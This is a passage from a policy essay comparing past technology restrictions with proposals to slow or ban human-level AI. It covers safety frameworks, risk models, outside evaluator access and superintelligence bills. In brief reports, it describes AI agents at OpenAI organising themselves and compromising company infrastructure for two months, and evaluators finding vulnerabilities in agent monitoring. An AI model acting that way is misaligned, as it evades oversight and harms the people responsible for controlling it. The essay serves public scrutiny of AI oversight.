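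The norm has survived that breach, but support for it has become more conditional. *Do CRISPR Germline Ethics Statements Cut It?* describes a shift, noted by the German Ethics Council, from forbidding germline editing until researchers know the risks to allowing it once they do. Both positions permit the same experiments, but the newer one gives researchers a reason to start collecting data on the risks. Even the organisers of the 2018 summit, who considered clinical trials too risky then, said it was time to define a path towards them.

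Better technology has increased the pressure on restrictions against gene-edited babies. *New breakthroughs may bring us closer to gene-edited babies* (Hunt, 2026) reports that editing embryos to make babies is illegal in 70 countries. It also reports that two new studies changed single letters of an embryo's DNA with much less damage than older methods. Some embryos still ended up with the change in only some of their cells, or with changes to the wrong genes. In May 2025, three gene and cell therapy organisations called for a ten-year global moratorium on heritable genome editing. They repeated the call that November in response to companies' efforts to make such editing seem normal, according to *Global Scientific Consortium Re-affirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (ISCT, 2025).

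Most couples at risk of passing on a disease can test their embryos and use an unaffected one instead of editing. NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026) describes Nicole Ezra, who has an inherited condition that causes growths in the gut that can become cancerous. Each embryo of a parent with this condition typically has a 50% chance of inheriting it, so among five embryos there is a 97% chance (1 − 0.5^5) that at least one is unaffected. But Ezra and her husband needed several rounds of treatment to get an unaffected embryo, and she then miscarried.

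The couple have now invested in Origin Genomics, a startup that hopes its safety data will persuade Congress to lift the American ban. Alta Charo, a bioethicist, worries that clinics will open in countries with looser rules. The restriction has therefore lasted longest where people had little reason to break it, and it is weakening as some families and investors find reasons to do so.

### Mirror life

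All known life builds its proteins from "left-handed" molecules and its DNA from "right-handed" ones. A mirror bacterium would be made of the mirror images of these molecules. Nobody has made one yet. In December 2024, a group of 38 scientists, including some who had hoped to make one, urged that mirror bacteria not be created.

Adamala, Agashe and colleagues explain in *Confronting risks of mirror life* (2024) that immune systems recognise bacteria largely by the shapes of their molecules, so a mirror bacterium could probably evade many of the defences of people, animals and plants. The viruses that normally kill bacteria couldn't infect it either. Engineers could make it depend on a nutrient found only in laboratories, but it might evolve to survive without the nutrient, or another scientist could remove the safeguard. The benefits of making one look small, because chemists can make useful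 mirror molecules, including drugs, without a mirror organism. Adamala and colleagues therefore propose something close to Kurzweil's fine-grained relinquishment. They want to forbid attempts to make mirror bacteria and prevent the production of key parts, such as a complete mirror genome, while leaving research on mirror drugs alone.

The warning changed what many scientists and funders were willing to support. In 2019 the US National Science Foundation had awarded $4 million to a group that wanted to build mirror cells, and Chinese and European funders had paid for related work. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) reports that researchers have scaled back or dropped these projects, and that the scientists behind the warning don't believe anyone is now trying to make a mirror bacterium. The July 2026 policy on viruses also bars federal money for making mirror organisms. UNESCO's bioethics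 committee has recommended a global moratorium. *Mirror Life*, by the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, calls for governments to agree on red lines well before anyone can make such an organism.

But there is no binding global ban. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, by hosts of a September 2026 meeting on the subject in Singapore, notes that existing restrictions largely don't cover private funding and that scientists disagree about where restrictions should begin. A mirror ribosome, for example, would make mirror proteins easier to manufacture but would also be a large step towards a mirror cell. Researchers in Minnesota have assembled an ordinary-handed synthetic cell that can copy its genome and divide for a few generations. Dario Amodei has warned that a sufficiently powerful AI could greatly shorten the time needed to create a mirror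 bacterium.

In *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (2026), Kalra, Crawford and colleagues argue that waiting for problems and then adapting would offer little protection, because there are few reliable warning signs and containment might become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeds. They want the United States to promise not to make mirror life even if it suspects that another country is trying. Truman made no such promise about the hydrogen bomb, though he would have been giving up a weapon with a clear military use.

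Mirror life is also a counterexample to Wang's claim that people must build a dangerous thing before they can understand its dangers. Biologists worked out the main risks from experiments on single molecules. The evidence that mirror bacteria could evade immune systems is still uncertain, as Ireland points out, but biologists can check their reasoning without making an organism. AI researchers have found it harder to predict a machine's behaviour from its parts.

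It is too early to call the restriction on mirror life a success. Adamala and colleagues estimate that the ability to make it is at least a decade away, and it is easier to give up something nobody can yet do. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) also notes that mirror bacteria appear to have no substantial benefits, whereas nuclear weapons gave their owners a strategic advantage. Responsible scientists may be the easiest people to persuade, and *A Firebreak for Mirror Life*, in Issues in Science and Technology, points out that deliberation among them does nothing to stop someone who wants to cause a catastrophe.

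### What separated success from failure

The table compares these cases on five conditions that could make a restriction easier to keep or a breach easier to survive. The entries are rough judgements.

| Technology | Few builders | Visible activity | Weak demand | Good substitutes | Reversible errors | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Yes | Mostly | At first | Few | Yes, as it turned out | Moratorium held, rules later loosened |
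| Enhanced viruses | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Not after a pandemic starts | Pauses held where the government paid |
| Biological weapons | Yes | No | Mixed | Yes | Not always | Soviet Union cheated for years |
| Nuclear weapons | Yes | Mostly | No | Allies' protection | No | Spread slowed after the first bombs |
| Gene-edited babies | No | Partly | Weakening | For most couples | Not for the child | One known breach |
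| Mirror life | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | Untested |
| **Human-level machines** | **For now** | **Partly** | **No** | **For some uses** | **So far** | **Undecided** |

The two weapons treaties seem to have had different results mostly because a uranium plant is much easier to find and inspect than a germ weapons laboratory. Both treaties had to restrain governments with military motives. Having nuclear weapons as a substitute helped Nixon give up biological weapons, but a substitute can't be enough on its own, because Soviet leaders also had nuclear weapons and built biological ones anyway.

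A ban is more likely to fail when more laboratories are able to break it, because all of them have to comply. Suppose each laboratory that could build a banned organism has a 1% chance of doing so each year. With three such laboratories, the chance that none of them builds it in ten years is 0.99^30, or 74%. With 20, it is 0.99^200, or 13%. Technologies usually become cheaper and easier to copy, so a ban that starts with three capable laboratories may later have to restrain 20.

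A restriction can withstand more breaches if the harm is reversible, though reversibility doesn't make people more likely to obey. He Jiankui's gene editing put three children and their possible descendants at risk, but China could still punish him and tighten its rules afterwards. A single escaped mirror bacterium might leave no such opportunity. One known breach in a decade is therefore a fair success for a restriction on gene editing, but would be a disaster for one on mirror life.

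### How human-level machines compare

Only a handful of companies lead the development of human-level machines, which makes restriction somewhat easier. But no single funder could stop them as NIH could have stopped the biologists, and rivals can often copy their methods. The work is harder to hide than biological weapons work but easier to hide than nuclear weapons work. A data centre big enough to train a leading model is hard to conceal, but outsiders can't see what is being done inside it. In July even OpenAI took days to discover what its own agents were doing.

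Demand is the biggest obstacle to restricting AI. A mirror bacterium would be useless until somebody finished it, and probably not worth much even then, whereas AI companies can sell each model on the way to a human-level machine. Maas similarly argues that past restraint was easier when a technology needed years of uncertain work with no profitable uses along the way, when one institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. In 2022 he judged that these conditions were weak or absent for AI. Public dislike has since become a stronger factor, and about two-thirds of Americans say AI is developing too quickly, but people who worry about AI may still buy it.

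Specialised systems can substitute for some uses of a human-level machine, such as forecasting hurricanes, but they offer a poor substitute to anyone who hopes, as Bostrom does, that superintelligence will cure ageing. People have so far been able to repair the damage from known AI incidents, including the attack on Hugging Face. If AI starts causing damage they can't repair, it will look more like mirror life than like recombinant DNA.

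A voluntary moratorium like the 1974 pause on some recombinant DNA experiments would be much harder to maintain for AI, because a company that paused could lose its customers to a rival that kept going, whereas the biologists lost seven months of research. Nuclear weapons are a more encouraging precedent in that inspections and treaties limited their spread despite strong demand. But every new nuclear power has to make or obtain its own weapons-grade uranium or plutonium, while someone who steals a finished AI model needs only enough computers to run it. Restraint that begins after the first human-level machine may therefore come too late.

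### Can so few cases predict anything?

These six cases are a weak basis for prediction. If a reader counts four of the restrictions as successes, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate would run from about 22% to 96%, even if the six were a random sample. Five yes-or-no conditions can also combine in 32 ways, and six cases can cover at most six of them, so many theories about what matters would fit the cases equally well.

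The cases aren't a random sample either. Maas argues that people underestimate how common restraint is because they remember the weapons armies built and forget those that were only proposed. One of his examples is Edward Teller's idea for a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima. Maas has collected about 160 candidate cases of delay, restraint or abandonment. His collection is the closest thing to a systematic survey, but he says many of the cases need much more analysis.

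Some of his examples have little to do with deliberate restraint. He attributes the decline of early electric cars to the masculine image of petrol cars and a taste for touring, but batteries of the time also stored too little energy for long trips. He also cites a programme to develop "machines that think", which DARPA, the US military's research agency, dropped in the early 1990s. DARPA moved the money to more practical computing, so this is poor evidence that anyone would give up a machine that worked.

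Hidden failures create the opposite bias, making restrictions look more successful than they were. In 1985 a historian could easily have counted the Biological Weapons Convention as a success, and there may be other secret breaches that nobody has found. No historian could study a restriction whose failure had killed everyone.

History is therefore not a reliable basis for estimating the probability that a ban on human-level machines would hold. But a single counterexample is enough to refute the claim that people never give up a powerful technology once they can build it, and South Africa built six nuclear bombs and then dismantled them.

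## What does caution require, and is it practised?

Scientific caution differs from ordinary development only if builders slow down when there is evidence of danger. No funder can enforce rules on the leading AI companies as the NIH did with biologists, and the companies have mostly written their own. Those rules are useful only if outsiders can check them and the companies follow them even when doing so costs money.

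### The plan to pace the frontier

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models so that safety work can keep up. He gives two reasons. AI has greatly sped up AI research since about the summer, and the attack on Hugging Face made him worry about what a similar swarm could do with more ability. He fears that within 6 to 12 months one could take over the entire internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers. His plan has three steps:

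1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices, report incidents and assess how it trains its models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

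Amodei committed Anthropic to the first of the three steps immediately, whatever other companies did, but most of the slowing would come from the other two. The Indian Express reports that he wants models to pass a series of checkpoints, with evidence of alignment that matches their capabilities. He would also consider limits on training compute or on the use of AI to improve AI. This would pace training rather than stop it. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the idea.

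Amodei believes that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability would greatly reduce the risk, if companies spent the time on alignment. He thought differently in 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Musk and Yoshua Bengio signed it, but Amodei and Altman did not, and the companies kept training them.

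Amodei still thinks that pause made little sense, because researchers couldn't have done much with the time. The models of 2023 couldn't act coherently as agents or deceive people to any significant degree. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He says today's models are an almost endless source of insight.

This is a good reason to think that a month of safety research achieves more now than it did then. But Amodei says himself that a slowdown would also give the public time to discuss how to use AI, and legislators could have started on that in 2023. The same argument could justify putting off a pause forever, because next year's models will always be more informative than this year's. At some point the danger of waiting has to outweigh what researchers would learn from a better model, and Amodei now thinks companies are close enough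 to that point to slow down.

### Thresholds and safeguards

Since 2023, AI companies have published safety frameworks, which are policies for dealing with severe risks. A framework names a dangerous capability, the safeguards a company needs before a model reaches it, and what the company will do if the safeguards aren't ready. For example, a company might decide that a model able to copy itself to outside computers needs monitoring that catches 99% of attempts. If a model has this ability and the monitoring catches only 90%, the company has to hold the model back until the monitoring improves. METR lists frameworks from eight companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI.

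One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns recursive self-improvement. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the threshold is met when Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is plausibly the cause. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that by then the company plans to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development and to have made its models harder to steal.

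METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic ran from 1.3 to 3, so the true factor could be below or above the threshold of two. If Anthropic must act unless it can show that the factor is below two, it has to act now, but it can wait if it must act only once someone shows that the factor is above two. The word "expect" favours acting early, but so far Anthropic itself has decided what to expect.

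The companies have weakened what they promise to do when safeguards are missing. Anthropic's original 2023 policy required it to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models. OpenAI said in 2025 that it might relax its own requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic gave up its unconditional commitment to pause, arguing that the world could become less safe if careful developers stopped while others continued. That may be true, but if every company's promise lapses when a rival goes ahead without safeguards, the least careful company sets the standard for all of them.

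Frameworks increasingly rely on safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues warn in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) that a safety case no longer proves that anyone understands the risk. Companies work under time pressure, and AI can write a coherent document that no person has thought through.

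Barrett and colleagues propose that the person who approves a model state what she understands and what she doesn't. Assessors would then test whether she can explain the argument, reason from it, predict what the system will do, challenge the case and revise it. The idea is sensible, because someone who can't say what evidence would change her mind is unlikely to notice that evidence when it appears. The researchers have worked through the method for a fictional robotics company but haven't yet given the tests to a decision-maker.

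### Can a company be both safe and on time?

A company can promise to limit the danger and also promise not to fall far behind, without knowing whether it can do both. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, works out when the two promises are compatible. The first is a ceiling on the monthly hazard, meaning the rate at which a permanent loss of control would occur if it hadn't happened already. The second is a deadline, which stands for the company's lead over a rival. In the model,

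monthly hazard = (*h* + *k* × *v*) × e^(−*S*).

Here *h* is the danger of using the current model for a month, *k* is the danger of each step to a stronger model, and *v* is the speed of progress. *S* is the stock of safety knowledge, and adding 0.69 to it halves the hazard.

Gan's example begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when AI outperforms top experts at nearly all cognitive tasks. This takes 18 months at full speed, and the lead over the rival allows 12 more, so the limit is 30 months. The ceiling on the hazard of catastrophe is 0.049 a month for three companies together, or about 1.6% each. Without any safety knowledge, the final model's hazard would be 2.82 a month, which means about a 94% chance of catastrophe within a month.

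That hazard is 57 times the ceiling, so safety research has to halve it about 5.8 times (2^5.8 ≈ 57). If a company put all its compute into safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months, and the work would take 5.8 × 2.9 ≈ 17 months. This fits within 30 months, though the company also has to build the machine in that time. If safety research were half as productive, the work would take 34 months, and the company could not keep both promises. The same is true at any productivity below 57% of Gan's central figure.

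The company could spend a year on safety research alone and then develop the machine on the original schedule, a year late. In the example, compute doubles every six months, so the company has four times as much after a year. It can then do the research it originally planned with 12.5% of its compute instead of 50% and use the rest for safety. The company can keep both promises this way if productivity is at least 69% of the central figure.

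| Plan | Productivity of safety research | Risk of catastrophe | Loss of services over five years | Loss over two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | Central figure | 75% | None | None |
| A year of safety research first, then all spare compute for safety | 69% of central figure | 8% | 13% | All |
| The same | Central figure | 2% | 13% | All |
| 7.5 months of safety research first, then some compute for customers | Central figure | 8% | 4.1% | About half |

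Cutting the risk from 75% to 8% would mean giving up only 13% of five years' services, but customers would get nothing for the first 30 months. Few companies could survive that. Anthropic, for example, has purchase commitments and leases worth $900.9 billion, of which $70.7 billion falls due in the year to September 2027, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). The plan with 7.5 months of safety research is more realistic, but it depends on safety research matching Gan's central figure for productivity.

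Nobody has measured that productivity. Gan takes the 18 months, the 75% and the rival's 12 months from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The group also judged that capping each company's risk, as estimated by outside assessors, would reduce the overall risk to about 40%. Gan treats this as equivalent to a year's pause and infers that ordinary safety research removes 8.3% of later hazard each month, or about 64% a year.

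In the earlier example for Bostrom's timing model, safety work removed only a fifth of the risk each year. At that rate, the work would take about six and a half years instead of 17 months, even with all compute devoted to safety. The result is also sensitive to the initial risk. If the risk at full speed were 25% and the ceiling stayed the same, the work would take about ten and a half months. The model is therefore more useful for identifying what a company would need to know than for predicting how long safety work will take.

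It also shows that a monthly ceiling can be misleading. If the three companies each stayed at a seemingly strict limit of 1.6% for 30 months, the total risk would be 77%, slightly more than at full speed. The plans in the table have a much lower total risk because their hazard is far below the ceiling most of the time. Gan points out that a budget for the total hazard would limit the risk directly. Either rule would need assessors who can estimate the hazard, and experts still disagree about whether the chance of catastrophe is nearer 0.4% or 10%.

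Slowing down doesn't help by itself. It spreads the same advances over more months, and the existing models remain dangerous in the meantime. In one of Gan's examples, limiting research compute would raise the risk by 5.4 percentage points if safety research achieved nothing. Amodei is therefore right to insist that companies use the time for safety work.

Gan's model can also be used to test whether researchers should wait for more informative AI models before pausing. In it, a year's pause at the start, with the freed compute going to safety research, reduces the risk from 75% to 15%. Pausing immediately is still best even if safety research becomes three times as productive as AI models improve. The best starting date moves to month 9 only if half of the early knowledge also becomes useless for the final AI models. After about month 16, starting a pause with ordinary safety work adds more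 danger than it removes, because the AI model in use is already too dangerous.

The large estimated benefit of a year's pause is consistent with Amodei's claim but isn't independent evidence for it, because Gan calculated the productivity of safety research from a forecast that extra safety work would help a great deal.

### Letting outsiders look

A threshold or a ceiling means little unless the company lets outsiders check it. OpenAI let three researchers from METR and Redwood Research investigate the July attack, but on terms it set itself. The Indian Express reports that the researchers could read the agents' logs only in OpenAI's offices. They first visited for two days, then returned twice, and learned only on the last day how the agents had organised themselves.

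OpenAI also limited the investigation to the week of the attack, although the agents had been active for two months. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood, thinks the part it left out may matter more, because the agents had massively compromised OpenAI's infrastructure. OpenAI replied that it had invited the researchers and supported the publication of their report, and that the collaboration set an important precedent. OpenAI's report covered the full two months, but in less depth than METR's.

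The investigation revealed far more than the public would otherwise have known. Still, a company under investigation shouldn't get to choose which week the investigators study. Trade secrets are a weak excuse. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, points out that outsiders get access to nuclear and aircraft systems, whose makers also care about their intellectual property.

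Anthropic used to set strict terms for outside reviewers too. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* using only the company's internal report. Anthropic could veto publication or remove any passage, though it removed nothing. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* describes much better terms, which Anthropic announced on October 15. Six METR employees now have company hardware, office space and access to internal tools. They can publish without approval, subject to limited redactions of material such as customer data and some details of model design.

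METR can also tell readers what kind of information it had to remove and whether it agreed with the removal, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. That makes it harder for Anthropic to use redactions to hide embarrassing findings. But METR is the only evaluator with this much access, and evaluators in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers still need permission to publish. OpenAI has promised something similar.

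Jacob Krell, who works at a security company, says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab. Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, but Krell notes that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners. Small teams can still find faults. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood had spent three weeks testing OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents and had found new vulnerabilities.

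Finding some faults is much easier than finding all of them. Suppose a company has ten serious faults, and evaluators have time to check a random fifth of its work. They have an 89% chance of finding at least one fault (1 − 0.8^10), but only about a one-in-ten-million chance of finding all ten (0.2^10). A critical report from embedded evaluators is therefore strong evidence of a problem, but a clean report is weak evidence of safety.

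Evaluators can also be targets of theft. METR disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models earlier this year, though it believes they reached no sensitive information. METR also still depends on companies for access. The METR and Redwood researchers say in a footnote to their report on the July attack that their work relies on strong working relationships with companies.

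### What the companies have done

Some of the pressure for restraint comes from inside AI companies. In late July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of the major ones signed a petition calling for a way to slow AI development, according to The Straits Times' *Are we losing control of AI?*.

OpenAI has gone furthest in stopping work. It paused training on GPT-6 Astra for a little more than two weeks before releasing the model to a limited group, The Indian Express reports, and was still holding back its largest planned training run in September while it put new safeguards in place. Two weeks may be enough to fix a known fault, but it is about 4% of the shortest delay Amodei has in mind. The delay to the larger run could matter more, depending on how long it lasts and what OpenAI requires before going ahead.

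Anthropic's record is mixed. In its August risk report, it told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was just below two, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but it called a factor above two plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

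That choice of words matters because the threshold is exactly two. METR accepted Anthropic's view that the risk was low and objected mainly to how the company applied its rule. But an early warning is supposed to come while the danger is still low. A company that waits until it is sure it has crossed the threshold loses part of the time the warning was meant to provide.

Anthropic changed its position within three months. In early November it told investors that it might imminently meet the threshold. In an amended filing on November 10, it said it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models rather than on observations of current ones. Cotra had already concluded from METR's report that the company had met it. Anthropic deserves some credit for inviting the assessment that contradicted it and for acting on its forecast, but the public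 can't check the timing because of the redactions in METR's report.

In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defends the redactions. He accepts that they make METR's work harder to check, but says the details are commercially sensitive and useful to other developers. The second reason is a good one, because spreading the methods would defeat the purpose of pacing. But Anthropic also profits from keeping them secret, so it is useful to have evaluators who can say whether they agree with a redaction.

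Anthropic has kept building stronger models. It released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, less than two months after Amodei's essay. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the company also finished training three unreleased models between July and October. This is consistent with the plan, because Amodei said pacing would not halt training and the only step he promised to take alone was to admit evaluators.

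Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, draws the same conclusion from the company's October filing for investors. He says Anthropic will do the rest only if the whole industry does. By his account, Anthropic's core business plan is recursive self-improvement, and the company expects to lose to rivals without it. Amodei writes in his essay that companies should pursue this "very carefully, if at all". That advice is hard to reconcile with the plan Mowshowitz describes, and it would be more convincing if the company's income didn't depend on that plan.

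Anthropic has a reasonable argument against a company pausing alone for a long time. If a company two months ahead of its nearest rival stops for a year, the rival takes the lead after two months and continues to advance the frontier. But the leader could pause for up to two months without losing its place or needing anyone's agreement. OpenAI's two-week pause shows that a company can manage a short delay even in a close race.

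### Too weak or unnecessary?

Some critics think voluntary pacing is far too weak. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who leads the AI Futures Project, complains that a corner shop has to follow more safety rules to sell a hot sandwich than OpenAI does to run thousands of agents. Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic member of Congress, says he can't be sure the July attack was unprecedented, because companies don't have to report such incidents. Senator Bernie Sanders wants a legally required pause instead of a voluntary slowdown.

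The companies' record gives these critics a good deal of support. Anthropic and OpenAI have become more willing to let outsiders inspect their work, but they have done little to slow it apart from OpenAI's pauses. Inspection can reveal that a company is going too fast, but METR has no power to make it stop. Six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, have signed an agreement with the White House on independent evaluations, which extends inspection more widely but does not give inspectors the power to stop a company.

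Others think pacing is unnecessary. Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, disagreed with the call for a slowdown, as did President Trump, who blamed a "SICK conspiracy" for public worry about AI and said that only China was happy about it. A slowdown might reduce Nvidia's chip sales, though that doesn't make Huang wrong. If the sceptics are right about the risk, pacing needlessly delays medical benefits. But the first step of Amodei's plan, embedded evaluators, causes hardly any delay, so doubts about the danger are a poor reason to oppose it.

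In 2023 the researchers Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and Margaret Mitchell criticised the pause letter for focusing on hypothetical threats and ignoring how people were already misusing AI. This is a fair criticism of a pause aimed only at future models, but it applies less to incident reporting and outside inspection, which could also expose present harms.

The second step of the plan faces a legal obstacle even if every company wants to slow down. Competitors who agree to limit how fast they improve their products risk breaking competition law, and The Indian Express reports that the idea has already raised this concern inside the leading companies. Amodei wants the government to waive the restrictions. A law binding all the companies would avoid the problem, and none would have to wait for the others to go first.

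## What would a prohibition forbid, and could it hold?

In September 2026, legislators in Washington and London introduced bills that would bind every AI company in their countries. The bills go much further than the pacing Amodei wants, because they would make some machines illegal to build. Both target superintelligence, but companies would probably build human-level machines on the way there. A ban therefore has to take effect before superintelligence is reached, and the proposals differ considerably on where it should start.

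### Four proposals

The shortest proposal is the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can do it "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. The accompanying text describes superintelligence as AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, so human-level machines would stay legal. The signatories did not specify who would enforce the ban or how anyone would establish that scientists agree.

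Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, turn the same idea into a draft treaty. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, formerly the Singularity Institute, which Muehlhauser once ran. Their treaty would forbid training runs that use more than 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP), the single arithmetic steps a computer performs. Inspectors would have to approve and monitor runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, so the treaty would forbid training another model with that much computation. People could keep using existing models.

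The treaty would also stop research into better training methods for general AI, with exceptions for specialised systems such as self-driving cars. The United States and China would run it through a council in which each has a veto. The treaty would last until certain conditions were met, such as several years of success in solving alignment problems, and that could take decades. Scher and colleagues mainly fear superintelligence, but their treaty would in practice cover human-level machines too, because they want to stop before anyone builds one that can automate AI research.

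The American bill's definition seems to have narrowed between the bill's announcement and its introduction. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a September 3 summary from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, gave a definition covering systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, which includes human-level machines. According to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), the bill that Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar unveiled on September 23 covers systems that exceed human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out humanity's disempowerment. By itself, that definition would not cover a machine that only matched people.

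But the bill also bans any system with even one "precursor" trait. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) reports that the first trait on the list is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. A human-level machine could very likely do AI research, so the bill would ban such machines too. The ban on superintelligence would be permanent, while a separate pause on the most advanced AI would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had set safety rules.

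The British bill is a draft published by the campaign group ControlAI. The *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines superintelligence as AI that could seriously damage national security because it can neutralise or get round the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. One human-level machine couldn't do that, but 100,000 copies might. The draft would also make it a crime to automate AI research, or to deliberately make an AI system better at hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money or developing dangerous technology on its own. It is hard to see how a company could build a human-level machine without doing at least one of these.

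| Proposal | What it forbids | Would it stop human-level machines? | When it ends | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | Developing superintelligence | No | When scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public supports it | Left open |
| Draft treaty | Large training runs and research towards superintelligence | Yes, in practice | When alignment and other conditions are met, perhaps after decades | The United States and China, with inspectors |
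| US bill | Superintelligence, and any system with a precursor trait | Yes, through the traits | Never (the separate pause ends once rules exist) | A new federal department |
| UK bill | AI that could overpower the state, and automated AI research | Probably, through the rules on research and skills | No end date | The Home Secretary |

Neither bill is likely to become law soon. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* notes that bills from individual members of Parliament, such as the Labour MP Alex Sobel's, very rarely pass. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that the British government won't support Sobel's bill but is exploring narrower measures on national security. In the United States, Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, but President Trump could still veto a ban. Casar now favours a "skinny bill"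 that would ban only recursive self-improvement, which he thinks some Republicans might support.

The idea has respectable backers in Britain. Lord Hunt, a Labour peer, opened a debate in January on an international moratorium (Parallel Parliament, 2026). A former defence secretary argues in a commentary for RUSI, a defence think tank, that superintelligence is a threat on the scale of nuclear war.

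### Where to draw the line

Training compute is the easiest thing to limit, because a company knows how much it will use before it starts. The draft treaty lets people keep up to 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, together worth about $500,000 in 2025, without monitoring. At full rated speed, these chips would take two years to perform 10^24 operations, so nobody could easily hide a forbidden training run on them.

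But researchers keep finding ways to reach the same level of ability with less compute. According to Scher and colleagues, the amount needed has fallen by a factor of three each year. If that continued for three years, a run of 10^24 FLOP would achieve what takes 2.7 × 10^25 now. To keep the same protection, the limit on unmonitored chips would have to fall from 16 to less than one (16/27 ≈ 0.6). That is why the treaty restricts research as well as chips. Its drafters say that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they see no other way to keep inspectors out of people's homes.

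A limit on training also does nothing about models that companies have already trained. Scher and colleagues warn that once AI can substantially automate AI research, governments would also have to control how people run models. They wrote in 2025, before METR found that AI was sharply speeding up research at Anthropic, and AI may already have reached that stage. If so, a treaty signed today would need much more intrusive monitoring than the one they drafted.

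A limit on capability targets the danger more directly, but it depends on tests that a company can run only after it has built the model. It also depends on careful wording, and the US bill shows how hard that is. Reason complains that the bill would outlaw today's leading models. Its best evidence is the press release in which the bill's own sponsors said that current models can hack into computers and automate research to build smarter AI, because the bill forbids both abilities.

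The complaint seems right. The bill covers possessing, funding and deploying such a system as well as developing it, so a company could break the law by running a copy of a model it had bought. And if every leading model is already illegal, the temporary pause would add little. The sponsors may want this, but it is far more drastic than a ban on superintelligence, and it would take away benefits that the draft treaty preserves.

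A numerical threshold would be clearer than "greatly accelerate", but hard to prove in court. Even with access to Anthropic's internal data, METR could only roughly estimate the speed-up at the company. Reason also objects that the criminal penalties cover recklessness as well as intent. Developers can't always predict which abilities will emerge from training, and the threat of prison gives them a reason to keep quiet about unexpected results. The British draft would also punish recklessness, but it would protect people who took the required precautions and then reported an accident.

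The British draft has a different weakness. It doesn't count research as automated if a person has specified or approved the work before each important stage, so a company could comply by having an employee sign off each one in advance. The rule would limit recursive self-improvement if she understood what she was approving, but would change almost nothing if she signed whatever the AI put in front of her.

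In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, argues that the main danger comes from systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence, and that people should build tools that lack at least one of these qualities. A program that predicts the shapes of proteins is intelligent but narrow, and it acts only when someone runs it. A self-driving car acts on its own but can only drive. A human-level machine would have all three qualities, so Aguirre's limit would rule it out but allow nearly all specialised systems.

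Autonomy is easy to add to a language model. A short program can feed a chatbot's answers back to it as new instructions and let it run commands, which is roughly how companies turn language models into agents. A rule against the combination would have to cover everyone who could write such a program, not just the company that trained the model. Aguirre also wants to cap training compute at about 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times the draft treaty's limit.

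### Machines that answer questions but don't act

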